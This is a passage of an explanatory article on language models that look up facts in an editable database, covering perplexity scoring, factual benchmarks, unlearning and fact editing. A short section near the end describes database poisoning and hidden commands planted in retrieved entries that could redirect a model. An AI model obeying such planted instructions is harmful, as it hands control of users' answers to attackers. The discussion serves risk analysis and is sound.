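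Reinforcement learning could provide this practice. *KG-Reasoner* (2026) trains a model to search a database of linked facts and rewards it for retrieving facts instead of relying on its own knowledge. The reward for $n$ searches is

$$R_{\text{search}} = \min(0.5n,\ 0.8)$$

The model earns a reward of 0.5 for one search and a total of 0.8 for two or more. The cap discourages pointless searches, but a third search adds nothing to this reward, even if the question requires it. The model then has to learn to make that search from a separate reward for the correct final answer.

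## Accuracy compared with a model that memorises

Lookup models predict text better than standard models of the same size, and they get many more facts right. The size of the advantage depends on how researchers score the lookups, and some published comparisons are less fair than they appear.

### Perplexity when the text contains lookups

Perplexity is calculated from a model's average loss per token, but a lookup adds tokens that the original text doesn't have. Researchers have to decide whether to include the query tokens in the average, and whether to insert the correct fact or whatever the search returns.

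Zhao and colleagues report three versions of perplexity, which differ on these two points:

| Version | Value inserted | Do query tokens count? | Costs it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | The correct one | No | Writing the query, and failed or wrong searches |
| Dynamic | Whatever the model's own query returns | No | Writing the query |
| Normalised | The correct one | Yes | Failed or wrong searches |

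All three divide by the number of tokens in the original text, $N$. If $L_{\text{text}}$ is the loss on those tokens and $L_{\text{query}}$ is the loss on the query and its markers, normalised perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{norm}} = \exp\left(\frac{L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{query}}}{N}\right)$$

The other two versions leave out $L_{\text{query}}$.

In the Napoleon example, which uses made-up probabilities, the three tokens of the restated date had a total loss of 0.07, and the query had a loss of 0.56. On those three tokens, the lookup model's static perplexity is 1.02 and its normalised perplexity is 1.23. A standard model that has memorised the date has a perplexity of 1.05, which is worse than the lookup model's static perplexity but better than its normalised perplexity. If the standard model hasn't memorised the date, its perplexity is about 21, which is worse than both. The lookup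 model's dynamic perplexity is also 1.02 when the search succeeds, but it rises to 100 if the search returns the wrong date and the model then gives each correct token a probability of 1 percent.

Dynamic perplexity also gives the model some help. The software starts each lookup where the annotator placed one, so the model doesn't have to decide when to search, and the marker signals that a fact comes next.

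### Perplexity results

Zhao and colleagues trained models of four sizes on Wikipedia and tested them on 1,000 passages they had held back. The last column of the table is an estimate calculated from their results that includes the penalties for writing queries and for bad searches.

| Model | Standard | Dynamic | Normalised | Static | Both costs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124 million | 14.1 | 11.8 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 14.0 |
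| Llama 2 design, 176 million | 8.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 design, 355 million | 12.2 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 11.5 |
| Llama 2 design, 382 million | 7.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

The two designs split text into tokens differently, so their perplexities aren't comparable. In each row, the lookup model beats the standard model on all three published measures.

The estimate starts from static perplexity, which leaves out losses from the query and from bad searches. Normalised perplexity adds the query loss, and dynamic perplexity adds the loss from bad searches. Adding losses means multiplying perplexities, so the combined figure is dynamic times normalised, divided by static. With both losses included, the 382-million-parameter model's advantage shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.3, and the smallest model's advantage almost disappears.

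This estimate understates the model's accuracy because it counts only one way of producing the text. The model could also have written the same sentence with a different query or with no lookup. A complete calculation would add up the probabilities of all these routes, but Feldman and colleagues point out that there are too many. The fairest figure for the largest model is therefore probably between 6.3 and 7.4, which is still better than the standard model's 7.7.

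Co-LMLM writes only one marker per lookup, so its queries add little to its loss. Feldman and colleagues tested it on 1,000 articles from Simple English Wikipedia, which mostly restates facts from the main Wikipedia in other words. At 135 million parameters, dynamic perplexity was 11.8 for Co-LMLM and 14.4 for the standard model. At 360 million, it was 10.5 and 14.0. They also calculated a worst case that uses real search results and counts the loss on the marker. Co-LMLM still did better than the standard model, so the evidence for its advantage is stronger than the evidence for the relational LMLM's.

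They also report that the 360-million-parameter version of Co-LMLM trained on web text has a lower perplexity than SmolLM2, an open model of the same size trained on over 40 times as much text. Some of that advantage on Simple English Wikipedia probably comes from the final stage of Co-LMLM's training, when half the text was Wikipedia. The result on web pages is more persuasive, because SmolLM2's training data included the test pages. Co-LMLM needed the larger database for that result, and did poorly when it could search only Wikipedia entries.

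Crespin and colleagues compare KARLA with the same Qwen3 models fine-tuned on plain text, using a normalised measure of perplexity. On the YAGO test paragraphs, KARLA reduced perplexity by 19 percent for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters (from 8.79 to 7.09), and by 12 percent for the largest, which has 8 billion (from 5.77 to 5.08). The test favours KARLA because GPT-5 mini wrote the paragraphs around facts from the database, and because the 22 percent of tokens that come from lookups count toward the length of the text but add nothing to the loss.

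### Factual scores

Perplexity is measured over every word in a text, and most words state no fact, so the factual tests are a more direct measure of how well the database supplies facts. The table compares the largest relational LMLM with its standard counterpart and with three models trained by other organisations.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
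| Relational LMLM, 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 21.1 | 47.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 40.3 | 67.3 | 29.4 |

The relational LMLM didn't raise its FactScore by writing less. It made 33.7 claims per biography, compared with 32.4 for the standard model.

The largest gain is on PopQA. The four relational LMLMs all scored between 49.6 and 52.0, so a model with 124 million parameters did about as well as one three times its size. Accuracy on these questions seems to depend more on the database and the search than on the model.

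Feldman and colleagues ran five tests, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA Verified. In the table, "web" marks models trained on web text as well as Wikipedia.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 360 million | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| Rebuilt relational LMLM, 360 million | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
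| Standard, 360 million, web | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 11.9 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million, web | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 25.4 | 22.7 | 1.4 | 45.8 | 12.5 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 45.1 | 24.0 | 2.1 | 57.2 | 17.5 |

Co-LMLM beats the standard model on every test, though on T-REx the versions trained only on Wikipedia differ by just 1.1 points, which is close to the margin of error. Adding web text to the training data raised Co-LMLM's TriviaQA score by 5.5 points, even though the default database for these tests contains only Wikipedia. The extra training must therefore have improved the model's queries, the knowledge stored in its weights, or both.

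The larger SmolLM2 model, which was trained on 11 trillion tokens and uses no database, beats Co-LMLM on TriviaQA and T-REx. On PopQA and SimpleQA Verified, it answers less than half as many questions correctly as Co-LMLM does. Co-LMLM scores lower on T-REx partly because it fails to start some lookups, since forcing a lookup raises its score to 59.3, above the larger SmolLM2's.

KARLA has the highest scores of the three systems:

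| Qwen3 size | PopQA, original | PopQA, KARLA | FactScore, original | FactScore, KARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.4 | 78.6 | 22.8 | 53.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 22.3 | 79.0 | 23.7 | 53.7 |
| 4 billion | 23.4 | 80.9 | 24.2 | 58.9 |
| 8 billion | 27.3 | 80.6 | 26.4 | 57.3 |

The smallest KARLA model answers nearly three times as many PopQA questions correctly as the largest original model. It and the original model of the same size both make about 40.5 claims per biography, so its higher FactScore doesn't come from making fewer claims.

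However, PopQA suits KARLA unusually well. Its questions come from Wikidata, the main source of YAGO, so the database contains many of the answers in nearly the form the test expects. KARLA also benefited from the unambiguous names and entity descriptions in its prompts.

### Does a small model match Llama 2 7B?

Zhao and colleagues say that their 382-million-parameter model matches the factual precision of Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger. The smaller model scores 2.1 points lower on FactScore, a gap too small to measure reliably with 100 biographies. On T-REx, it scores 2.4 points lower even with forced lookups, and that gap is probably real because the test uses 11,615 statements. On PopQA, it scores 21.6 points higher.

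The biography test also puts Llama 2 at a disadvantage. Every model received the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by the person's name and the start of a sentence. The version of Llama 2 tested had not been trained to follow instructions, and for the footballer Ko Itakura it produced something like a bookselling page that called him the author of *The Artist's Way*. The relational LMLM was trained only on Wikipedia, so it continues the prompt with an encyclopedia entry. Part of the difference between such models therefore comes from the kind of text they produce rather than the facts they have learned. This doesn't explain the standard model's errors, since it trained on the same Wikipedia text and still described Ko Itakura as a pop album.

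Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is now a modest baseline. Llama 3.1 8B, released a year later, beats the relational LMLM by 8.4 points on FactScore and 9.2 on T-REx. But it scores almost the same as Llama 2 on PopQA, so the newer, slightly larger model did not close the gap on obscure facts.

### The SimpleQA comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5

Feldman and colleagues report that Co-LMLM, which has 360 million parameters, scored 21.7 percent on SimpleQA Verified, in line with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test's public leaderboard. This is a striking score for a model of that size, but Co-LMLM could search a database, while the other models had to answer from memory, as the test is designed to require.

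The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how capable the models are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would very likely answer many more of these questions with a search tool. Even SmolLM2's 360-million-parameter model improves from 1.4 to 17.9 percent when software adds four Wikipedia passages to its prompt. Most of Co-LMLM's score thus comes from access to Wikipedia, which ordinary retrieval can also provide. GPT-4o mini (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) are also no longer among the strongest models.

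The standard model trained on the same text is a fairer comparison, and it scored 1.3 percent. The database lets a very small model answer about one in five questions that it would otherwise almost always get wrong, though it still fails on nearly four in five.

### Why the relational LMLM has two different scores

The relational LMLM scored 50.8 on PopQA in the original paper, but the version that Feldman and colleagues rebuilt scored only 26.6. They describe theirs as a stronger baseline, yet it scored lower on all three tests that the papers share:

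| Test | Original, 382 million | Rebuilt, 360 million | Differences in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 50.8 | 26.6 | The original had rewritten prompts, and the rebuilt version had a stricter limit on where the answer could appear |
| T-REx | 58.1 | 47.4 | The original had a forced lookup at the missing word |
| FactScore | 31.9 | 22.9 | Different prompts, people and grading models |

For PopQA, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 add the beginning of an answer to each question. After "What is Ufa the capital of?", the prompt continues "Ufa is the capital of", and the model completes the sentence. The relational LMLM learned to start lookups in sentences of this kind. In the examples that Feldman and colleagues print, Co-LMLM answers plain questions without such an opening.

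They also count an answer only if it appears in the first 100 characters of the output, while Zhao and colleagues accept it anywhere. Stricter scoring can't explain the whole drop, because the standard models' scores differ by only 6.5 points between the papers, compared with 24.2 for the relational LMLMs. LMLM-Asker, which writes its queries as questions, scored 43.2 under the strict rule and used the same embedding model for its searches as the rebuilt relational LMLM.

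The plain questions are the more likely cause. Co-LMLM's training includes questions throughout, and LMLM-Asker is trained to write them, but the relational LMLM is trained mostly on encyclopedia prose. On T-REx, where every prompt is an unfinished statement, the rebuilt relational LMLM and Co-LMLM both scored 47.4. Running the rebuilt model with the rewritten prompts would test this explanation. Until somebody does, Co-LMLM's 20-point lead on PopQA is weak evidence that vector queries are better than written ones. Its 11-point lead on FactScore is stronger evidence, because that test doesn't use questions.

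In their comparison, Crespin and colleagues list the relational LMLM's scores under the wrong model names. The scores they give for the 382-million-parameter model, 52.0 on PopQA and 23.9 on FactScore, belong to the 355-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design. The 382-million-parameter model's scores are listed under a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, which in the original paper is an ordinary model with no database. KARLA is still well ahead once the scores are matched to the right models. But the relational LMLM's published scores come from harder questions, which use the original ambiguous names, and this explains part of KARLA's 28-point lead on PopQA.

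### General language ability

If facts and language skills depend on each other, removing facts from training could harm the model in other ways. Both Cornell teams checked for this with the same five multiple-choice tests of common sense and simple science.

The relational LMLM's scores are too close to chance to be conclusive. The 382-million-parameter model got 29.1 percent on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25, and 56.1 percent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, where guessing gives 50.

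Co-LMLM's web-text version is a better test. It averaged 55.1 percent, compared with 55.0 for the standard model and 30.7 for guessing. It scored 2.3 points higher than the standard model on CommonsenseQA and 2.3 points lower on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. The lower ARC Easy score could mean that it lost some science knowledge, but each comparison involves one training run per model, and two runs of the same recipe might differ by this much. The Wikipedia-only version averaged 40.6 percent, 1.2 points below its standard counterpart, while the rebuilt relational LMLM was 0.3 points above that counterpart.

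These results suggest that offloading facts does little harm to basic language understanding, but they also cast doubt on one expected benefit. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model that doesn't have to memorise facts can devote more of its capacity to language and reasoning. If so, Co-LMLM should do better than the standard model on tests like these, at least once its scores are well above chance, but the two models had the same average. Co-LMLM may have used the saved capacity to write and copy lookups, or the tests may be too coarse to detect an improvement.

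### Reasoning and larger models

None of these five tests requires long reasoning, and the Cornell models are too small for researchers to measure it well. Zhao and colleagues expect the benefits of offloading to remain after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, because that stage mainly changes the way a model responds rather than its knowledge. They haven't tested this on general instructions.

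There is some evidence that a small model can reason without memorising much. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 40 billion distinct tokens of instructions and responses. It scored 84.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 75.5 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Its training text included large collections of mathematics problems, so it had plenty of practice at the kind of reasoning GSM8K tests. On MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, it scored 60.7 percent, below Olmo 3's 65.8 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest pairing such a model with an external store of facts, but they did not build one.

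The effect of scale probably depends on how well known the facts are. SmolLM2's TriviaQA score rose from 25.4 to 45.1 between its 360-million-parameter and 1.7-billion-parameter versions, while its PopQA score rose only from 22.7 to 24.0. If larger models follow the same pattern, a database will help them less and less with general knowledge but will still help with obscure facts. KARLA's results support the prediction about obscure facts up to 8 billion parameters, where the database still added 53 points on PopQA. There is no comparable evidence for models above 382 million parameters that were trained from scratch with lookups.

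## What stays in the weights, and what editing the database changes

Experiments clearly show that editing the database changes what a lookup model writes. They are less conclusive about what remains in the weights, so it is less certain that deleting an entry removes a fact completely.

### Loss on the returned values

In their fine-tuning runs on invented authors, Zhao and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the value tokens to see whether it had memorised the facts. The loss on these tokens fell quickly with ordinary training, which means the model was memorising the values, but stayed high throughout with masking.

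Masking makes this result likely whether or not the model has learned the facts. Masked training never teaches the model to write anything at the point where the software inserts a value, so the model would predict badly there even if it had learned the fact from another sentence. A stronger test would be to prompt the model for the same facts in ordinary prose and in several phrasings, since Jang and colleagues' models could state a capital in one phrasing but not in another.

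### Running the models without a database

Both Cornell teams also tested their finished models with the database switched off. Feldman and colleagues subtracted 100 from the score of every lookup marker before the model chose each token, so the model almost never started a lookup and had to write from its weights. The table compares the results with those of standard models of the same size, trained on the same text.

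| Lookup model | FactScore, standard | FactScore, no database | T-REx, standard | T-REx, no database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational LMLM, 124 million | 10.7 | 14.9 | 41.2 | 32.0 |
| Relational LMLM, 176 million | 10.1 | 11.3 | 46.3 | 34.9 |
| Relational LMLM, 355 million | 14.4 | 10.4 | 44.9 | 36.4 |
| Relational LMLM, 382 million | 14.0 | 12.8 | 52.0 | 38.5 |
| Co-LMLM, 135 million | 10.4 | 18.0 | 38.2 | 21.7 |
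| Co-LMLM, 360 million | 10.0 | 18.7 | 46.3 | 27.4 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million, web | 11.9 | 16.2 | 50.5 | 33.3 |

Both papers emphasise how far scores fall without the database. On FactScore, the largest relational LMLM drops from 31.9 to 12.8, and the 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM trained on Wikipedia drops from 34.2 to 18.7. These drops show that the models depend on the database for much of their accuracy, but they don't measure what is in the weights, because a model that had memorised as much as a standard model would also lose whatever the database added. It is better to compare the models' scores without the database to those of a standard model of the same size, which show how much a model memorises when training doesn't discourage it.

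On T-REx, all seven lookup models score below their standard counterparts, by 8.5 to 18.9 points. On TriviaQA, the web-text version of Co-LMLM also scores lower without its database than the standard model does, at 9.2 against 18.6. This is the best evidence that training kept facts out of the weights.

PopQA is less informative because the standard models memorised few of its obscure facts. The 135-million-parameter Co-LMLM scores 15.4 without its database and the standard model scores 15.2. Some of those correct answers are probably guesses, since a model can often guess a person's occupation or a town's country from the name.

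The FactScore results suggest the opposite, since five of the seven lookup models score higher without a database than the standard model does, including all three versions of Co-LMLM. The gap of 8.7 points for the 360-million-parameter version trained on Wikipedia is too large to be chance. Models may write vaguer biographies without lookups, which could raise their scores because it is easier to say correctly that somebody was an American actor than to name the films. The number of claims per biography would help to check this, but neither Cornell paper gives it for these runs. Co-LMLM may instead have learned more about these people from the text around the lookups than the standard model did. Until somebody tests which explanation is right, the FactScore results are not evidence that the facts left the weights.

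The low T-REx scores may also understate how many facts the weights store. In the training text, a statement like "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" usually continues with a lookup, so the model has learned to open a lookup there rather than write "actor". When the software blocks the lookup marker, the model has to continue in a way that was rare in training, and it might fail to write the occupation even if the weights store it. Researchers could test this by briefly fine-tuning the model to state facts about other people without lookups, then running T-REx again. Neither team reports such a test.

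### KARLA keeps its old facts

KARLA leaves the facts in the model's weights. When Crespin and colleagues made every lookup fail, KARLA's PopQA scores stayed within 1.4 points of the original Qwen3 models' scores at every size, and its FactScores were higher than the originals'. The FactScores may have been higher because fine-tuning on encyclopedia-style paragraphs helped the models write biographies, and the entity descriptions in the prompt may also have helped.

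KARLA's PopQA scores also fall by more than 50 points without the database, so scores can fall steeply even when the weights have lost no facts.

### How facts enter the weights despite masking

Some facts reach the weights because the annotator missed them. Co-LMLM's annotator missed only 2.6 percent in the audit, but famous facts are probably harder to keep out than obscure ones because they appear more often. If the misses were random, a fact stated in 1,000 documents would appear as ordinary text about 26 times in each pass through the data, while a fact stated in one document would most likely be marked.

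Repetition within a document has a similar effect. The audit counted a second annotation of the same fact in a document as an error, so a perfectly annotated article would mark Napoleon's birth date once and leave later mentions as ordinary text. The model can usually copy the date from earlier in the article instead of memorising it. But in a long article, the first mention may lie outside the 4,096 tokens that Co-LMLM processes at once, where the model can't copy from it.

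The questions used to train Co-LMLM's search can also reveal facts. For example, the question about what Arun Kumar Sharma did before becoming a reader reveals that he became one. In the audit, 16 of the 790 annotations had a question that revealed a fact. A model that has memorised that Sharma became a reader can produce a lookup vector closer to the question's vector, so the search loss rewards memorising that fact.

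In the relational LMLM, the loss includes the queries, so the weights can learn information from them. In the biographies of Ko Itakura that Zhao and colleagues print, both versions of the model began with "Ko Itakura is the" and immediately looked up his "Position". Since that query makes sense for a footballer but would be odd for most other people, either the weights held some information about him or the model made a lucky guess from his name. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs some factual knowledge to write useful queries, and that some facts remain in the weights despite the masking.

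Co-LMLM's annotators leave well-known facts unmarked so that the model learns them in its weights. Deleting a database entry therefore can't remove these facts from the model.

### Deleting ten invented authors

The main deletion experiments use TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from the benchmark's training data. In the version both Cornell teams used, the model has to forget 200 of the questions (5 percent of the data) and retain the other 3,800.

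TOFU doesn't simply reward wrong answers. It compares the model with a "retain model", which trained only on the 3,800 questions and never saw the ones to be forgotten. The benchmark has two main measures:

- **Forget quality** is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the two models' behaviour on the 200 forgotten questions. A value above 0.05 means that the test can't reliably tell them apart.
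- **Model utility** averages three measures of answer quality on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world. One measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer, and the other two use the probabilities that the model gives to right and wrong answers.

Unlearning can therefore fail by changing the model too much. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, trains the model to raise its loss on the answers it should forget. After unlearning, the model behaves less like the retain model than it did before, and its utility drops to zero.

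The relational LMLM's database consists of GPT-4o's annotations of all 4,000 questions and answers. To make their fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama model forget, Zhao and colleagues deleted the entries for the 200 questions and left the weights unchanged. They compared this with methods that change the weights, mainly Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which treats the unwanted answers as bad examples and trains the model away from them.

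| Method | Model utility | Forget quality (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.60 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Retain model | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ |
| RMU | 0.58 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| NPO | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Relational LMLM, 1 billion, entries deleted | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Relational LMLM, 382 million, entries deleted | 0.43 | 0.70 |

NPO was the only one of six weight-changing methods to pass the forgetting test, but it lowered the model's utility from 0.60 to 0.45 and worsened its answers about authors it was meant to remember. Deleting entries from the database also passed the test, and did not reduce the model's utility.

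The utility figures are only roughly comparable across the two approaches. Two of the three measures use probabilities, which Zhao and colleagues calculated on annotated text for the LMLM and on plain text for the other methods. The 382-million-parameter model's utility of 0.43 also reflects its small size and limited training. Comparing each model before and after unlearning is more reliable, and deletion has a clear advantage in that comparison.

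Feldman and colleagues made the search harder by adding the invented authors to Co-LMLM's full Wikipedia database. Deleting the relevant entries again produced a p-value above 0.05 without reducing utility. NPO again reduced the utility of the SmolLM2 model of the same size.

TOFU leaves out two problems that an operator would face. First, the researchers knew which entries to delete because they had just added them, but somebody removing a real person from a database of 2.2 billion web entries would have to find every mention, including entries that contain only a date or a place name. Second, after a deletion, the search may return the next closest entry, perhaps a fact about a different author. TOFU doesn't necessarily penalise this, since a retain model that has never seen the author also has to guess, but a person who had asked a company to delete their records might still object to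 its model making up facts about them.

### Whether unlearning hides or removes a fact

The deletion results apply to facts that masking kept out of the weights from the start. They don't show that anybody can remove facts from an ordinary model by giving it a database.

Removing facts from an ordinary model is much harder, as Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found. They define removal by asking whether the weights would be different if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and a developer had trained a model on that date and then made it unlearn the date. If the unlearning removes the information completely, the final weights should give no clue to which of the two years was in the training text. In symbols,

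$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the trained weights, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can directly calculate what information remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger tested for it with an attack. In one experiment, they made Llama 3 8B unlearn the years of major twentieth-century events. They then retrained it on the correct years for 628 of the events and tested it on another 157. The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so retraining could not have taught the model the 157 answers. Any of those answers it recovered must have still been in its weights.

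The attack recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy the model had before unlearning, across three kinds of knowledge from its original training. This held for all three methods tested, including RMU, as long as the unlearning did little damage to other abilities. The methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, makes a related criticism. Methods that change the weights rely on test questions to reveal leftover knowledge, while methods that intervene as the model runs may suppress an answer but leave its internal representation intact.

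Deeb and Roger also found signs that facts added by later fine-tuning are easier to unlearn than facts from the original training. Every TOFU fact comes from fine-tuning, so NPO may work less well on a real person's data than it did on TOFU. TOFU is also an easy case for the lookup models because its facts appear in one small, carefully annotated dataset. A real person may appear in hundreds of documents, some with missed annotations.

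Masked training doesn't meet the strict definition of removal either. If Napoleon's birthday had been August 16, the training text would have restated a different date, and that date counts toward the loss, so the weights would probably differ slightly. The practical question is whether anybody could recover the date from the weights. Researchers could adapt Deeb and Roger's attack to test this, by fine-tuning a lookup model to state half of its offloaded facts without a database and then asking it for the other half. If it did no better than a similar model that had never seen those facts, the claim that masking keeps facts out of the weights would have much stronger support. The Cornell papers do not include this experiment.

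### Keeping memorised text in removable weights

Another approach leaves the facts inside the model but confines them to weights that a developer can remove. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan's MemSinks (2025) isolates memorised content in designated "sink neurons" during training, which makes it easier to unlearn later. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), by the same researchers, continues this work.

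Like offloading, this approach prepares for deletion during training instead of trying to remove information from a finished model. It doesn't require building or searching an external database. But a developer who switches off a group of neurons can't read which facts they contain, as they could with database rows, or correct a date by typing a new one. The approach is therefore better for removing a set of documents than for updating one fact.

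### Giving Bulgaria the facts of Slovakia

Updating a fact in the database only works if the model uses the new fact even when its weights store the old one. Crespin and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called Counterfactual YAGO. They picked 400 entities at four levels of popularity on Wikipedia and replaced all the facts about each with those of another entity of the same type. Bulgaria, for example, received Slovakia's facts, so its leader became Eduard Heger and its population 5,449,270. Swapping complete sets keeps the facts consistent with each other, so a small country doesn't get the population of a large one.

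The test has 1,072 questions about 52 relations, and an answer is correct only if it matches the altered database. The researchers compared three ways of giving a model the new facts:

1. KARLA's 4-billion-parameter model used the altered database, with no further training.
2. An ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size received all the new facts about the entity in its prompt, a method called graph RAG.
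3. Qwen3 models of several sizes were fine-tuned on the new answers, using differently worded questions from those in the test.

KARLA answered 96.1 percent of the questions correctly as soon as the database changed, compared with 87.3 percent for Graph RAG. The fine-tuned models needed hundreds of training steps to approach acceptable accuracy, although the larger ones learned faster. They would need more training for the next set of changes.

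The difference between KARLA and graph RAG depends on how well known the entity is:

| Popularity on Wikipedia | KARLA | Graph RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 97.3% | 89.1% |
| Second quarter | 95.9% | 93.2% |
| Third quarter | 95.6% | 92.3% |
| Highest quarter | 95.6% | 77.8% |

Graph RAG does worst on the most popular entities, where the model's memorized facts are strongest and compete with the prompt. For example, when the prompt gave an altered date of January 1, 1993 for Bulgaria's creation, the model answered January 1, 1946, which is neither the altered date nor the real one. Crespin and colleagues note that graph RAG's overall score depends on the prompt's wording, so better wording might shrink the 8.8-point gap, but they think it is unlikely to fix the drop for popular entities.

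KARLA's accuracy hardly changes with popularity, even though its weights hold the same kinds of memories. Crespin and colleagues attribute most of its remaining errors to choosing the wrong relation or entity, not to old facts overriding new ones. The relational LMLM's results on altered chains of facts showed that it can also follow edits through several steps.

The questions are short and have one answer each, which makes it easy for KARLA to start a lookup at the right place. In a long biography, it may generate some facts from its weights without a lookup, and those could be out of date. The experiment also changed only the facts stored under each chosen entity. If Bulgaria gets a new capital, the entry for Sofia may still describe the city as the capital of Bulgaria. An operator who makes a real correction has to find such related entries too.

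For KARLA, replacing a fact and deleting it have very different effects. If an operator replaces the name of Bulgaria's leader in the database, the model will probably use the new name. If the operator deletes the entry, the lookup fails and the model falls back on its weights, as it was trained to do. The weights may still hold the old name, so the model may give the name the operator wanted to remove. The software could prevent this by stopping the answer whenever a lookup fails.

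### Who controls the database

The altered answers in the Bulgaria experiment were all false, and KARLA gave them 96.1 percent of the time. The model cannot distinguish a correction from a mistake or a lie, so anyone who can edit the database can change the answers every user gets.

Many people may be able to influence what the database contains. YAGO draws mainly on Wikidata, which volunteers edit, and Co-LMLM's larger database comes mostly from web pages. Co-LMLM's operators can add new documents without retraining the model, but a false statement on an indexed page can then become an entry. Many correct copies of a fact offer limited protection, because Co-LMLM inserts only the closest match and doesn't check whether other entries agree. It could use a single false entry if that entry's context resembles the user's question more closely than the others do.

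A false answer is easier to trace when it comes from the database than when it comes from the weights, because an investigator can find the entry that supplied it. An operator can also compare two versions of a database and list every change, which nobody can do for the facts in two sets of weights. This helps only if the operator keeps old versions and records who made each edit. Tests of a model before its release are a poor guide to its later answers if the database changes afterwards, so the operator would have to review edits as carefully as new versions of the model.

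None of the three teams tested its system against entries planted by an attacker. The risk may grow with more capable models, because a model trained to follow instructions might obey a command hidden in an entry instead of treating it as a fact. An attacker could hide such a command in the free-form text that Co-LMLM inserts, or in the description that KARLA inserts along with each value.

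## How it differs from retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the obvious alternative to offloading because it also takes facts from a store that people can edit, and it works with almost any trained model. RAG adds retrieved text to a model's input, while offloading changes what the model learns in training. In the published comparisons, lookup models do better on obscure facts, and RAG does better when a passage contains the answer almost word for word. Most of these comparisons use a weak form of RAG.

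### RAG step by step

The method dates from 2020. Both Cornell teams compared their models with the same simple version:

1. Software splits English Wikipedia into passages of 100 words.
2. It builds an index that records which words occur in each passage.
3. When a prompt arrives, it picks the four passages that match the prompt best.
4. It places these passages in front of the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them.
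5. The model writes its whole answer without searching again.

The search uses BM25, a scoring formula from the 1990s. It scores each passage by the words it shares with the prompt, and rare words count far more than common ones. For "What is Ufa the capital of?", nearly all the points come from "Ufa". BM25 compares words rather than meanings, so a passage that says "born in" gets no points for matching "birthplace" in a question. Many RAG systems search with embeddings instead, which can match the two.

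Even a good search doesn't help if the model uses the passages poorly. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the passages give the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan's birth name, his date of birth and several of his television dramas. GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, used almost none of this and wrote about characters with complex emotions and two men trying not to get divorced. Llama 3.2 1B, a newer model that Meta trained to follow instructions, copied the name, the date and the dramas. But it also wrote that he was born in Busan and first appeared in musicals in 2001, details that aren't in the passages and that it either learned in training or made up. The finished biography doesn't show which sentences came from Wikipedia.

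Four retrieved passages also take up roughly 530 tokens, about half of what GPT-2 can process at once. A Co-LMLM lookup adds two markers and the returned text, so if that text averages four tokens, 88 lookups fit into the same space. But RAG adds its passages only once, before the model starts writing, while every lookup interrupts the writing.

### Earlier designs that narrow the gap

Several older systems come closer to offloading than this simple version does. Two of them, REALM (2020) and RETRO (2022), retrieve text during training as well as afterwards. REALM hides words in a sentence, fetches documents that might help, and trains the search and the model together to predict the hidden words. RETRO fetches stored chunks that resemble the text so far and feeds them into the model through extra layers instead of the prompt.

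Zhao and colleagues say both systems reduce memorisation, since the model can copy a fact when a fetched document contains it. But a fetched document often lacks the fact, and then the model can lower its loss only by memorising it. The Cornell training text, in contrast, always includes the answer to a marked fact.

kNN-LM (2020) leaves the trained model as it is and consults stored text at every token. Its store has an entry for each position in a large collection of text, consisting of the model's vector for the words so far and the token that came next. As the model writes, software finds the stored positions with the most similar vectors and works out how often each token followed. It then mixes this with the model's own prediction:

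$$p(x_t) = \lambda \, p_{\text{neighbours}}(x_t) + (1 - \lambda) \, p_{\text{model}}(x_t)$$

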